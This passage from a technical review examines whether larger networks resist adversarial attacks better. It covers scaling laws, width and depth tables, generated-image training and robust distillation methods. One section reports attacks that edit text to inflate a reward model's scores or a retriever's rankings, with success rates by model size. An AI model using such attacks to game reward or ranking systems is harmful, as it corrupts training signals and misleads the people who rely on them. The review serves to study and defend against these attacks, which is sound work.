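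The objection matters for *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022), which replicates the capacity experiments with more networks. Borji trained 26 small convolutional networks from five families, with roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 parameters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). He trained each network five times and attacked it with the single-step method and 20-step PGD. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, although some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

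However, Borji used only ordinary training, so his study does not replicate the result for adversarial training. His main plots also average clean and robust accuracy together, so a larger network can score higher just by making fewer mistakes on clean images. When he divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, the relationship with size remained but was weaker. Small gradients are also most likely to make PGD overestimate robustness when networks are trained without attacks.

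Provable defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by calculating an upper limit on the error that any attack in the perturbation set could cause, and training the network to lower that limit. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) applied one to MNIST with a perturbation size of 0.1. As the network became 2, 4 and 8 times as wide, the guaranteed limit on its error fell from 6.51% to 5.46%, 4.94% and 4.79%. At 16 times the width, the limit rose to 5.27%, which may mean that the widest network is less robust or that the calculation is less precise for it. Greater depth also lowered the limit, from 5.28% to 4.20% over three networks. So extra capacity can bring real robustness, at least for small networks on an easy task.

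### Width, depth and extra data

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* has the most careful comparison of width and depth on CIFAR-10. It covers twelve WideResNets, all with plain adversarial training and the usual bound of 8/255. The researchers trained two copies of each network on CIFAR-10 alone and two with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier. From each pair, they kept the copy that was more robust on validation images and tested it with two of the attacks in AutoAttack and a third strong attack, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain the results.

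The table gives robust accuracy without and then with the extra images.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. It is 2.4 points more robust without the extra images and 2.7 with them. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 adds 1.3 points on average without extra images and 1.8 with them. Some steps add nothing, such as going from width 15 to 20 at depth 28 on CIFAR-10 alone. Ten runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so differences of a few tenths are not worth interpreting.

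Depth can be a better use of parameters than width. The network with depth 46 and width 15 has about as many parameters as the one with depth 28 and width 20, and takes about as long to train. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust without extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

Unlike in Mądry and colleagues' figures, stability does not drop here as the networks get wider. The difference between clean and robust accuracy was 34.1 points for the smallest network and 34.0 for the largest, and with extra images it fell from 32.5 to 30.9. Greater width therefore does not necessarily make a network less stable, though none of these networks is as narrow as the simple ResNet of 2017.

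Other changes mattered more than size. Adding the extra images raised the smallest network's robust accuracy by 7.6 points. When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the network with depth 34 and width 20 improved from 52.91% to 56.82% after the researchers switched to TRADES, a smoother activation function, a larger batch size and an average of the weights over the course of training. This gain was larger than the gain from increasing the network's size sevenfold. Even the smallest network has 36 million parameters, three times as many as ResNet-18, so these results are weak evidence about the networks that usually serve as students.

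### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, using TRADES and 10-step PGD. They used 5 million to 100 million training images from image generators, and each network saw almost every image only once. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the FID, a score that is 0 when the generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

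Their main law has one term for size, one for data and one for the loss that remains however large both become:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Image quality enters through the other two quantities:

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy is close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, which converts the predicted losses into percentages. For 10 million images from their best generator (FID 1.65), the law gives roughly the following.

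| Parameters | Loss from limited size | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.158 | 58% |
| 11.2 million (as in ResNet-18) | 0.136 | 60% |
| 46.2 million (WideResNet-34-10) | 0.097 | 63% |
| 267 million (WideResNet-70-16) | 0.064 | 65% |

A WideResNet of ResNet-18's size should therefore be about three points less robust than WideResNet-34-10, and five to six points less robust than WideResNet-70-16. Doubling the number of parameters removes only 15% of the loss that comes from limited size, so each doubling helps less than the one before.

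More data can make up for a smaller network. By the same formula, the network with 11.2 million parameters would match the one with 46.2 million if it were trained on 28 million images instead of 10 million, and it would still take less computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues showed that this also works for larger networks. They trained a network with 79 million parameters on more data, using the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. When training compute is fixed, a bigger network has to be trained on fewer images, and past a certain size this makes it less robust.

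Using more data in place of a larger network works less well when the network is small. When fitting the law, Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs in which networks below 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million high-quality images, because small networks underfitted these large datasets. Their smallest network, with 6 million parameters, had a higher loss than the law predicted when it trained on a lot of data. Including the excluded runs hardly changed the law's constants, but the 28 million images in the example above are probably too few. This is some of the best evidence that small size is itself a limit that more data does not fully remove.

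The law also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, because the loss of 0.48 would remain even with unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect data. With unlimited images from the best generator, the ceiling would be about 84%. These are long extrapolations, and a second formula the researchers fitted to the same experiments gives a ceiling nearer 87% for perfect data. The best network they trained reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. They estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

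To see where the ceiling might come from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images that this network misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming people would recognise all the other images, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly seemed to show a different one. This contradicts the assumption behind the 8/255 bound, that such a small change never alters what a picture shows. Three observers from one research group are too few for a precise figure, but it seems that no network of any size could achieve part of the missing robust accuracy.

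Other work on scale also found diminishing returns. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also trained image classifiers adversarially, and found that robustness did not grow in proportion to size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, it compared published models that had been trained differently, and most of its "attacks" were random noise, masks and other changes not optimised against the model.

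Some recent experiments use language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that comparing a few sizes at one level of compute can be misleading, because the result may change once the attacker or the defender uses more compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) instead measures how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of robustness. One of its case studies uses spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The study counts the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack succeeds at most 10% of the time and the classifier is still within 2 points of its original accuracy. Larger models learn more from each adversarial example, but each round of training takes more compute. When training used a weak attack based on random tokens, no model reached the target.

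### Training images that small networks do not learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) tested whether small networks fail on the same images every time, which average accuracy does not show. They trained 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from each of four robust teachers. For each model, they took the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked it with 10-step PGD on all 50,000 training images. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models misclassified it under attack.

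The last two columns of the table give the number of images that every model trained with a particular method got wrong. The teacher in the last column is a robust WideResNet-34-10 that Lee and Chung call "Chen".

| Network | Wrong in all 60 models | Right in all 60 models | Wrong with plain adversarial training | Wrong with the Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
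| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The share of unlearnable images falls from 18% for MobileNetV2 to about 3% for the two WideResNets. On CIFAR-100, the number of unlearnable images falls from 14,727 for MobileNetV2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. The trend is clear without the WideResNet-34-10 figures, which are less certain because the paper gives the same two totals, 1,559 and 16,397, for both datasets, probably through a copying error.

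Lee and Chung found that small networks fail consistently on these images, whatever the random seed and across several training methods. They conclude that small networks cannot represent the features the images require, but there are several reasons to doubt that a shortage of parameters is the whole explanation.

- The networks differ in design as well as size. MobileNetV2, for example, has a very different structure from a WideResNet.
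- These are training images, so a large network may have memorised some of them by the time its test accuracy peaks. That would lower its count without making it more robust on new images.
- The number of images that all 60 models get right does not rise with size. Larger networks seem to vary more from run to run, and an image leaves the unlearnable set as soon as a single model gets it right.
- The training method matters a great deal. With the Chen teacher, WideResNet-34-10 consistently misses 9,682 images, but with plain adversarial training the same architecture misses only 2,608. Its capacity is the same in both cases.

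The number of unlearnable images also depends on the attack bound. For ResNet-18, it rises from 38 at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. At 4/255, half the usual bound, ResNet-18 has fewer unlearnable images than WideResNet-28-10 has at 8/255.

The clearest evidence against a simple lack of capacity comes from one of Lee and Chung's own experiments. They randomly shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's 5,217 unlearnable images, left all other labels unchanged and ran plain adversarial training for the full 200 epochs. By the end, the network predicted the shuffled labels for nearly 100% of these images under attack. ResNet-18 therefore has enough parameters to fit the images robustly, at least against the attack it trained on, but it doesn't do so before its robust test accuracy peaks.

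Fitting the unlearnable images doesn't seem to improve robustness on new images. Robust test accuracy followed almost the same path whether the unlearnable images had random or correct labels. When Lee and Chung instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, it fell sharply. They take this to mean that ResNet-18 memorises accidental details of the unlearnable images and learns nothing general from them. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why. ResNet-18 may be unable to represent the useful features in these images, or all six training methods may fail to find features that it could represent. This matters for distillation because a better training method could help only in the second case. The unlearnable images also affect which teachers suit a small student.

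Pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network, can help separate these possibilities. If a large network stays robust after losing most of its weights, then a small robust network exists, even if ordinary training at that size would never find it. In the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, training had in effect pruned the first layer. Only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. They acted as thresholds that set dark pixels to zero, so brightening a black pixel slightly had no effect on later layers. The other 29 filters were unnecessary in the finished network, though they may have helped training find the useful three. This evidence covers only one layer, on a dataset of nearly black-and-white images where thresholds work unusually well. Even there, the features alone were not enough. When the researchers built them into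 a network by hand but left out adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

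## Comparisons across published image and language models

Published models cover a far wider range of sizes than any single experiment, but the larger ones were usually also trained with more data, more compute and newer methods, so the most useful comparisons are between models from the same paper. In these comparisons on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's robust accuracy is about five percentage points lower than that of a WideResNet with three or four times as many parameters. Extra training images raise the accuracy of both networks, but the gap stays about the same. Without adversarial training, larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

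### RobustBench entries by size

Croce and colleagues offer 75 of the robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for download. The best of these is the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, slightly below the leaderboard's top entry. Nine of the 75 are ResNet-18s or PreActResNet-18s, a close variant, and the best of these reaches 58.50%.

Much of this 15-point difference is unrelated to size. The collection's fifteen WideResNet-28-10s share one design but range from 54.92% to 67.73%. Age also matters, since the best ResNet-18 dates from 2021. It was trained on generated images, as was a WideResNet-28-10 from the same paper that reached 63.38%. By 2023, a better image generator had helped raise that design to 67.31%. The collection has no ResNet-18 trained with the newer generator, but one that gained as much would reach about 62%.

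The collection includes both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet from several papers, and comparing models from the same paper removes most of these differences. The table shows robust accuracy for seven such pairs from six papers. The collection does not list extra training data separately, so the first column is based on the names of the models and papers.

| Extra training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | Difference |
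|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million generated | 58.50% | 63.38% (28-10) | 4.9 |
| Real photographs | 57.67% | 62.83% (34-10) | 5.2 |
| Generated | 57.09% | 60.97% (28-10) | 3.9 |
| Generated | 56.66% | 60.73% (28-10) | 4.1 |
| Generated | 55.54% | 60.27% (34-10) | 4.7 |
| None indicated | 52.48% | 57.81% (34-10) | 5.3 |
| None indicated | 51.06% | 58.04% (34-10) | 7.0 |

The average difference is 5.0 points. It is somewhat larger in the two rows without extra images, but two pairs are too few to show that extra data narrows the gap. The pairs are also not perfectly matched, since researchers may have tuned their settings for the larger network. The gains can be smaller among larger networks. Small, medium and large versions of XCiT (a transformer for images) from one paper scored 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58%.

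Some architectures also achieve more robustness than others with a similar number of parameters. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes RobustResNet-A1, which has 19.2 million parameters, 1.7 times as many as ResNet-18. Trained with 500,000 extra real images, it reached 63.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the WideResNet-34-10 in the second row of the table, which is over twice its size. In December 2022 it ranked seventh on the leaderboard, behind six models that each had at least 250 million more parameters. A larger version, with 39.4 million parameters, reached 61.10% without any extra images. Some of the robustness gap between small and large networks may therefore be due to the ResNet-18 architecture rather than size.

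### Generated images in place of a larger network

The 58.50% ResNet-18 had no robust teacher. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained it in three steps:

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The classifier is 95.68% accurate on clean test images but has no robustness.
2. Generate new images and label each one with the class the classifier picks.
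3. Train the robust network on a mixture of original and generated images.

With $f_{NR}$ for the ordinary classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ for the original images and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the generated ones, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, f_{NR}(x))\Big]$$

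where α sets the share of original images. In the experiments, TRADES took the place of the plain adversarial loss. The generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps.

| Network | Original images only | 1 million generated | 100 million generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | not reported | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
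| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images is more robust than a 24-times-larger WideResNet-70-16 trained on the original images alone. The WideResNet improves about as much when trained with the same generated images. The gap between the two networks was 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 with them. This increase could be chance, because ten runs of WideResNet-28-10 on the original images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The runs with 100 million images lasted five times as long as the standard ones, so not all of the improvement comes from the data.

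A shortage of data therefore explains much of ResNet-18's low score, but not why it scores lower than a large network trained on the same images. That gap is slightly wider than the five or six points that the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts for networks of these sizes.

Training on generated images also works better than distillation, at least in total accuracy. The best ResNet-18 student in Lee and Chung's 2025 study, trained only on the original images, reached 52.69% under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images and no robust teacher scored 5.8 points higher, which also puts it slightly above the student's teacher, a WideResNet-34-20 at 57.71%.

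Distillation and training on generated images look closer when each is compared with its own baseline. Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 reached 46.46% with TRADES alone, so distillation added 6.2 points. Gowal and colleagues had a higher baseline of 50.64%, partly because they used a smoother activation function and averaged the weights during training. Generated images added 7.9 points to that. Distillation also needed far fewer images. The comparison still shows that a student trained on 50,000 images is well below the accuracy its architecture can reach. The two methods could also be combined, with a student learning from a robust teacher on generated images.

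Small networks seem to depend more on how closely the extra images match the test images. Gowal and colleagues used images from BigGAN, another image generator, in place of real ones. They tested networks on these images and trained them on mixtures of BigGAN images and very blurry pictures drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class. When enough of the training images came from BigGAN, all the networks made few errors under attack and size hardly mattered. When only 1% did, ResNet-18 was 17.37 points less robust than WideResNet-70-16, even though that 1% covered all ten classes.

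This suggests that a better generator could narrow the gap. However, BigGAN's images are probably easier to classify than real photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that small networks underfit large sets of high-quality generated images. The benefit also depends on the dataset. Generated images added 4.07 points on SVHN, a set of house number photographs, but only 0.86 points for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, which already has 1.2 million training images.

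### A logarithmic fit to 36 image models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers much larger models, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. The study averages this rate over six groups of changes:

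- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent patterns of circles, diamonds, squares or knitting laid over the image, like those in some CAPTCHAs;
- a second set of such masks with adjustable shapes, colours and opacity;
- manipulations that use objects from COCO, another image collection;
- the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as noise and blur;
- the changes of style in ImageNet-R, such as artistic renditions.

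For a model with N parameters, the fitted success rate in percent is

$$141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

so doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about four points. Individual models can be far from the line. For the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, the formula gives about 20%, but the measured rate was 10.3%.

Larger models in the sample also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59. A fit with both variables gives a fall of 12.53 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 13.39 when parameters are fitted alone, and only 0.46 for every tenfold increase in images. Data may still matter, because the fit counts images and ignores their quality. DINOv2 trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on 155 times as many. The fit also doesn't separate the effect of size from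 the effects of training method and architecture. Larger DINOv2 models did better than smaller ones trained on the same data, which is clearer evidence that size helps against these changes.

Changes such as a random colour shift or a fixed mask do not depend on the weaknesses of the model under test. They sample only a few of the possible changes, whereas PGD and AutoAttack search for one that makes that particular model fail. A model can withstand nearly all random changes and still have an adversarial example close to every image. Croce and colleagues give an example in which they added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

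| Model | Accuracy in fog | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 38.8% | 49.25% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 22.0% | 53.42% |
| Adversarial training with extra images | 31.1% | 59.53% |

The model with no robustness to worst-case attacks performs best on images corrupted by fog. Fog is an extreme case, and adversarial training does help on average across the benchmark's corruptions. Still, a trend measured on corruptions could be weaker or absent under a worst-case attack. The 2025 study recommends repeating the fit with gradient-based attacks.

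Training on similar image alterations could also make up for a model's smaller size. After fine-tuning on masked images, a ResNet-50 recognised images behind a related mask about as well as a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters. The improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

### Language, retrieval and reward models

Attacks on language models replace, delete or insert pieces of text, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 bound used for images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, as finding that larger models were not consistently more robust. At a fixed model size, extra compute currently helps the attacker more than the defender. However, compute used for defence is more effective in larger models, so the defender could eventually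 gain the advantage. The larger spam classifiers in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* likewise learned more from each adversarial example.

The clearest contrast between ordinary and adversarial training comes from research on search engines. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank each document by how well its list matches the query's. The models were versions of the language model BERT with 0.5 million to 82 million parameters, not counting the table that converts words into numbers. The attack replaced important words in a low-ranked document with synonyms to raise its rank.

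With ordinary training, larger models tended to be more robust, but the results fluctuated too much for a scaling law to fit. After adversarial training, every size became more robust and the trend was smooth. For a model with N parameters, the fitted loss under attack was

$$\left(\frac{6.94\times10^5}{N}\right)^{1.14} + 0.22$$

and the curve explained about 91% of the variation between models. The part that depends on size falls from about 1.45 at 0.5 million parameters to 0.05 at 10 million and 0.004 at 82 million. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from enlarging the very smallest models, much as in the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

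The exact constants are less reliable than the trend. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the amount of training data, which gives the largest model a loss of about 0.09 on 480,000 examples, while the curve above gives it 0.22 on slightly more data. The attack also uses only synonyms, and a stronger one might produce different results.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and guide its training. They compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family that had no adversarial training as far as they knew. In one test, the attacker had up to 512 rounds of edits to make an answer that people had rejected score above the one they preferred. In another, the attacker inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeded if the answer's score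 rose. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Parameters | Random typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model, with 3 billion parameters, resisted edits best, and the largest did about as badly as the smallest. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as model size increased. There was only one model of each size, so the middle model's good result could be an accident of training, but the table doesn't support the idea that larger reward models are safer.

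Adversarial training made much more difference. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter reward model that Tamber and colleagues had trained. Training on such swaps reduced this to 68.3%, and to 42.0% at the strongest setting. Some of the protection may only force the attacker to search longer. Random edits succeeded against an adversarially trained retrieval model 9.28% of the time, but a longer and wider search raised this to 78.01%.

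The evidence that larger models better resist worst-case attacks comes mostly from models with adversarial training. Among these models, the evidence is stronger for image classifiers and small retrieval models than for large language models. Tamber and colleagues also adversarially trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters, but they measured its accuracy and its effect on chatbot training, not its resistance to worst-case attacks. It is still unknown whether large reward models gain more from adversarial training than small ones.

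## Training a small network on one robust teacher

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 students with one robust teacher were two to seven percentage points more robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. The successful methods attack the student at every training step, as adversarial training does, but replace some or all of the true labels with the teacher's soft labels. Distillation on clean images alone takes far less computation and can pass on most of a teacher's robustness, but it often fails. The oldest method, defensive distillation, used no robust teacher and gave no real protection.

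### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the true labels with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels of the first, at the same temperature.
3. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

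According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the inventors of defensive distillation considered its main appeal to be that the defender never has to generate adversarial examples. The method also appeared effective. On one network, it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% and shrank the gradients the attack relied on by a factor of $10^{30}$.

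Those tiny gradients turned out to be the only protection. Training at a temperature of 20 divides every logit by 20 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 20 times as large. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 5 after the division, which gives the likelier class a probability of 0.993. When the temperature is set back to 1, the difference is 100 and the other class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the gradient of the loss is almost zero.

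Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid this by shrinking the inputs to the softmax during the attack and making two other small changes. Their attack made the network assign a wrong class of their choice to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that the distilled network resisted such attacks no better than an unprotected one.

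### Distillation on clean images

Goldblum and colleagues tested distillation from a robust teacher. In every run below, the student trained only on clean images, with only soft labels as targets. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher clean / robust | Student | Student clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% / 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.92% / 0.0% |
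| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |
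| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 59.90% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% |

Distillation from the non-robust teacher transferred no robustness. Students of the robust ResNet-18 reached 86% to 90% of its robust accuracy, and this kind of distillation takes about an eighth as long as adversarial training. Large logits from a high training temperature, as in defensive distillation, can't explain most of this result. These students were trained at a temperature of 30, but a MobileNetV2 student trained at a temperature of 1 still reached 35.44% robust accuracy. Random flips and crops of the training images mattered more than temperature. Without them, robust accuracy was 32.05% instead of 38.21%, probably because the student was trained to match the teacher's output at fewer points.

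The two WideResNets were more robust than the ResNet-18 but produced much less robust students. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet reached 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points above its teacher's and close to that of an ordinary network. This suggests that the teacher had fitted its training images so closely that its soft labels were nearly hard labels, which made training on them much like ordinary training.

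*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) reports direct support for this explanation. Its ResNet-18 teachers passed on robustness well when they had been adversarially trained for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Teachers trained for longer stayed robust but no longer passed that robustness on. By then, the gap between their top two logits had become large on training images but was still small on test images. Because the student is trained only on the training images, it gets the confident labels.

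Even a small weight on the true labels also reduces robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues gave them 1% of the weight, robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, robust accuracy was 9.65%, while clean accuracy had risen to 91.58%. On CIFAR-100, a student trained only on soft labels had poor accuracy even on clean images. Adding 5% true labels raised clean accuracy to 75.94%, but robust accuracy was only 0.02%.

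Clean-image distillation does not penalise the student for being easy to attack. The student's robustness can come only from details of the soft labels that are hard for a non-robust network to reproduce, and these details are easily lost.

### ARD: matching the teacher under attack

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), which Goldblum and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adds the missing penalty. Write $f_T$ and $f_S$ for the probabilities from the teacher and the student, τ for the temperature and x′ for the attacked image. The loss is

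$$\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,f_S^{\tau}(x')\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_S^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

PGD finds the attacked image x′ by raising the student's cross-entropy with the true label. The student then learns to give the same output for x′ as the teacher gives for the clean image. TRADES is very similar, but it uses the network's own clean output instead of a teacher's, so Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* as a network distilling itself.

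With α = 1, a MobileNetV2 student distilled from the TRADES-trained WideResNet reached 50.42% accuracy under PGD. Distillation on clean images gave 21.69%, and adversarial training without a teacher gave 46.90%. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.93, the student reached 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%. Adversarial training without a teacher gave 22.80%.

Most of this robustness comes from the attacks used in training rather than from the teacher. A MobileNetV2 distilled with ARD reached 44.61% robust accuracy with a non-robust ResNet-18 as its teacher and 50.22% with a robust one, a gain of 5.6 points.

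ARD also helped when the teacher and student were the same size. Distilling a robust ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 raised accuracy under PGD from 44.46% to 51.21%. However, the original ResNet-18 was less robust than the much smaller MobileNetV2, so it had probably overfitted during its 200 epochs. Early stopping might have given some of the same gain.

ARD trains at a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, so it should be tested with attacks that still work when logits are large. Its robustness held up when Zi and colleagues ran AutoAttack on students of a WideResNet-34-10. The ARD MobileNetV2 reached 48.34% accuracy under attack, against 47.17% for TRADES without a teacher. The ARD ResNet-18 lost its advantage over TRADES, reaching 49.19% against 49.23%.

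Goldblum and colleagues also made a faster version that uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the student. It takes about as long as clean-image distillation. With the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, the student reached up to 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 21.69% under clean-image distillation.

### RSLAD: soft labels in every term

ARD still uses the true label to construct the attack and, if α is below 1, in the loss on clean images. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), the method of Zi and colleagues, uses the teacher's soft label in both places:

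$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big)$$

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big)$$

The temperature is 1 throughout, because Zi and colleagues found that robust soft labels did not need extra softening. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and compute the teacher's probabilities for each clean image. The teacher's parameters never change.
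2. Attack a copy of each image with ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255. Instead of the cross-entropy with the true label, PGD raises the KL divergence between the teacher's clean output and the student's output on the copy.
3. Run the student on both the clean and the attacked images, and compute the two KL terms.
4. Update the student's parameters in the direction that lowers their weighted sum.

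Here is the same step with made-up numbers for the cat from the earlier example. The teacher gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the student gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the attack changes the student's logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3. The student's probabilities become 0.363, 0.490 and 0.147, so it now classifies the cat as a dog.

The KL divergence from the teacher has risen from 0.043 to 0.264. If α is 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 0.043 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.22. On the attacked image, the gradients of the KL term with respect to the logits are −0.337, +0.210 and +0.127, so the update raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. A hard label would give −0.637, +0.490 and +0.147, pushing the dog logit down more than twice as strongly. The soft label corrects the mistake but keeps the information that this cat looks somewhat like a dog.

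Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 300 epochs, or about 117,000 such steps, and it reached 51.49% under AutoAttack. They also trained with ARD for equally long, which gave 49.70%. Replacing only ARD's attack with the RSLAD attack gave 50.35%, and replacing only the training loss gave 49.94%. Replacing both added 1.8 points, twice the sum of the separate gains.

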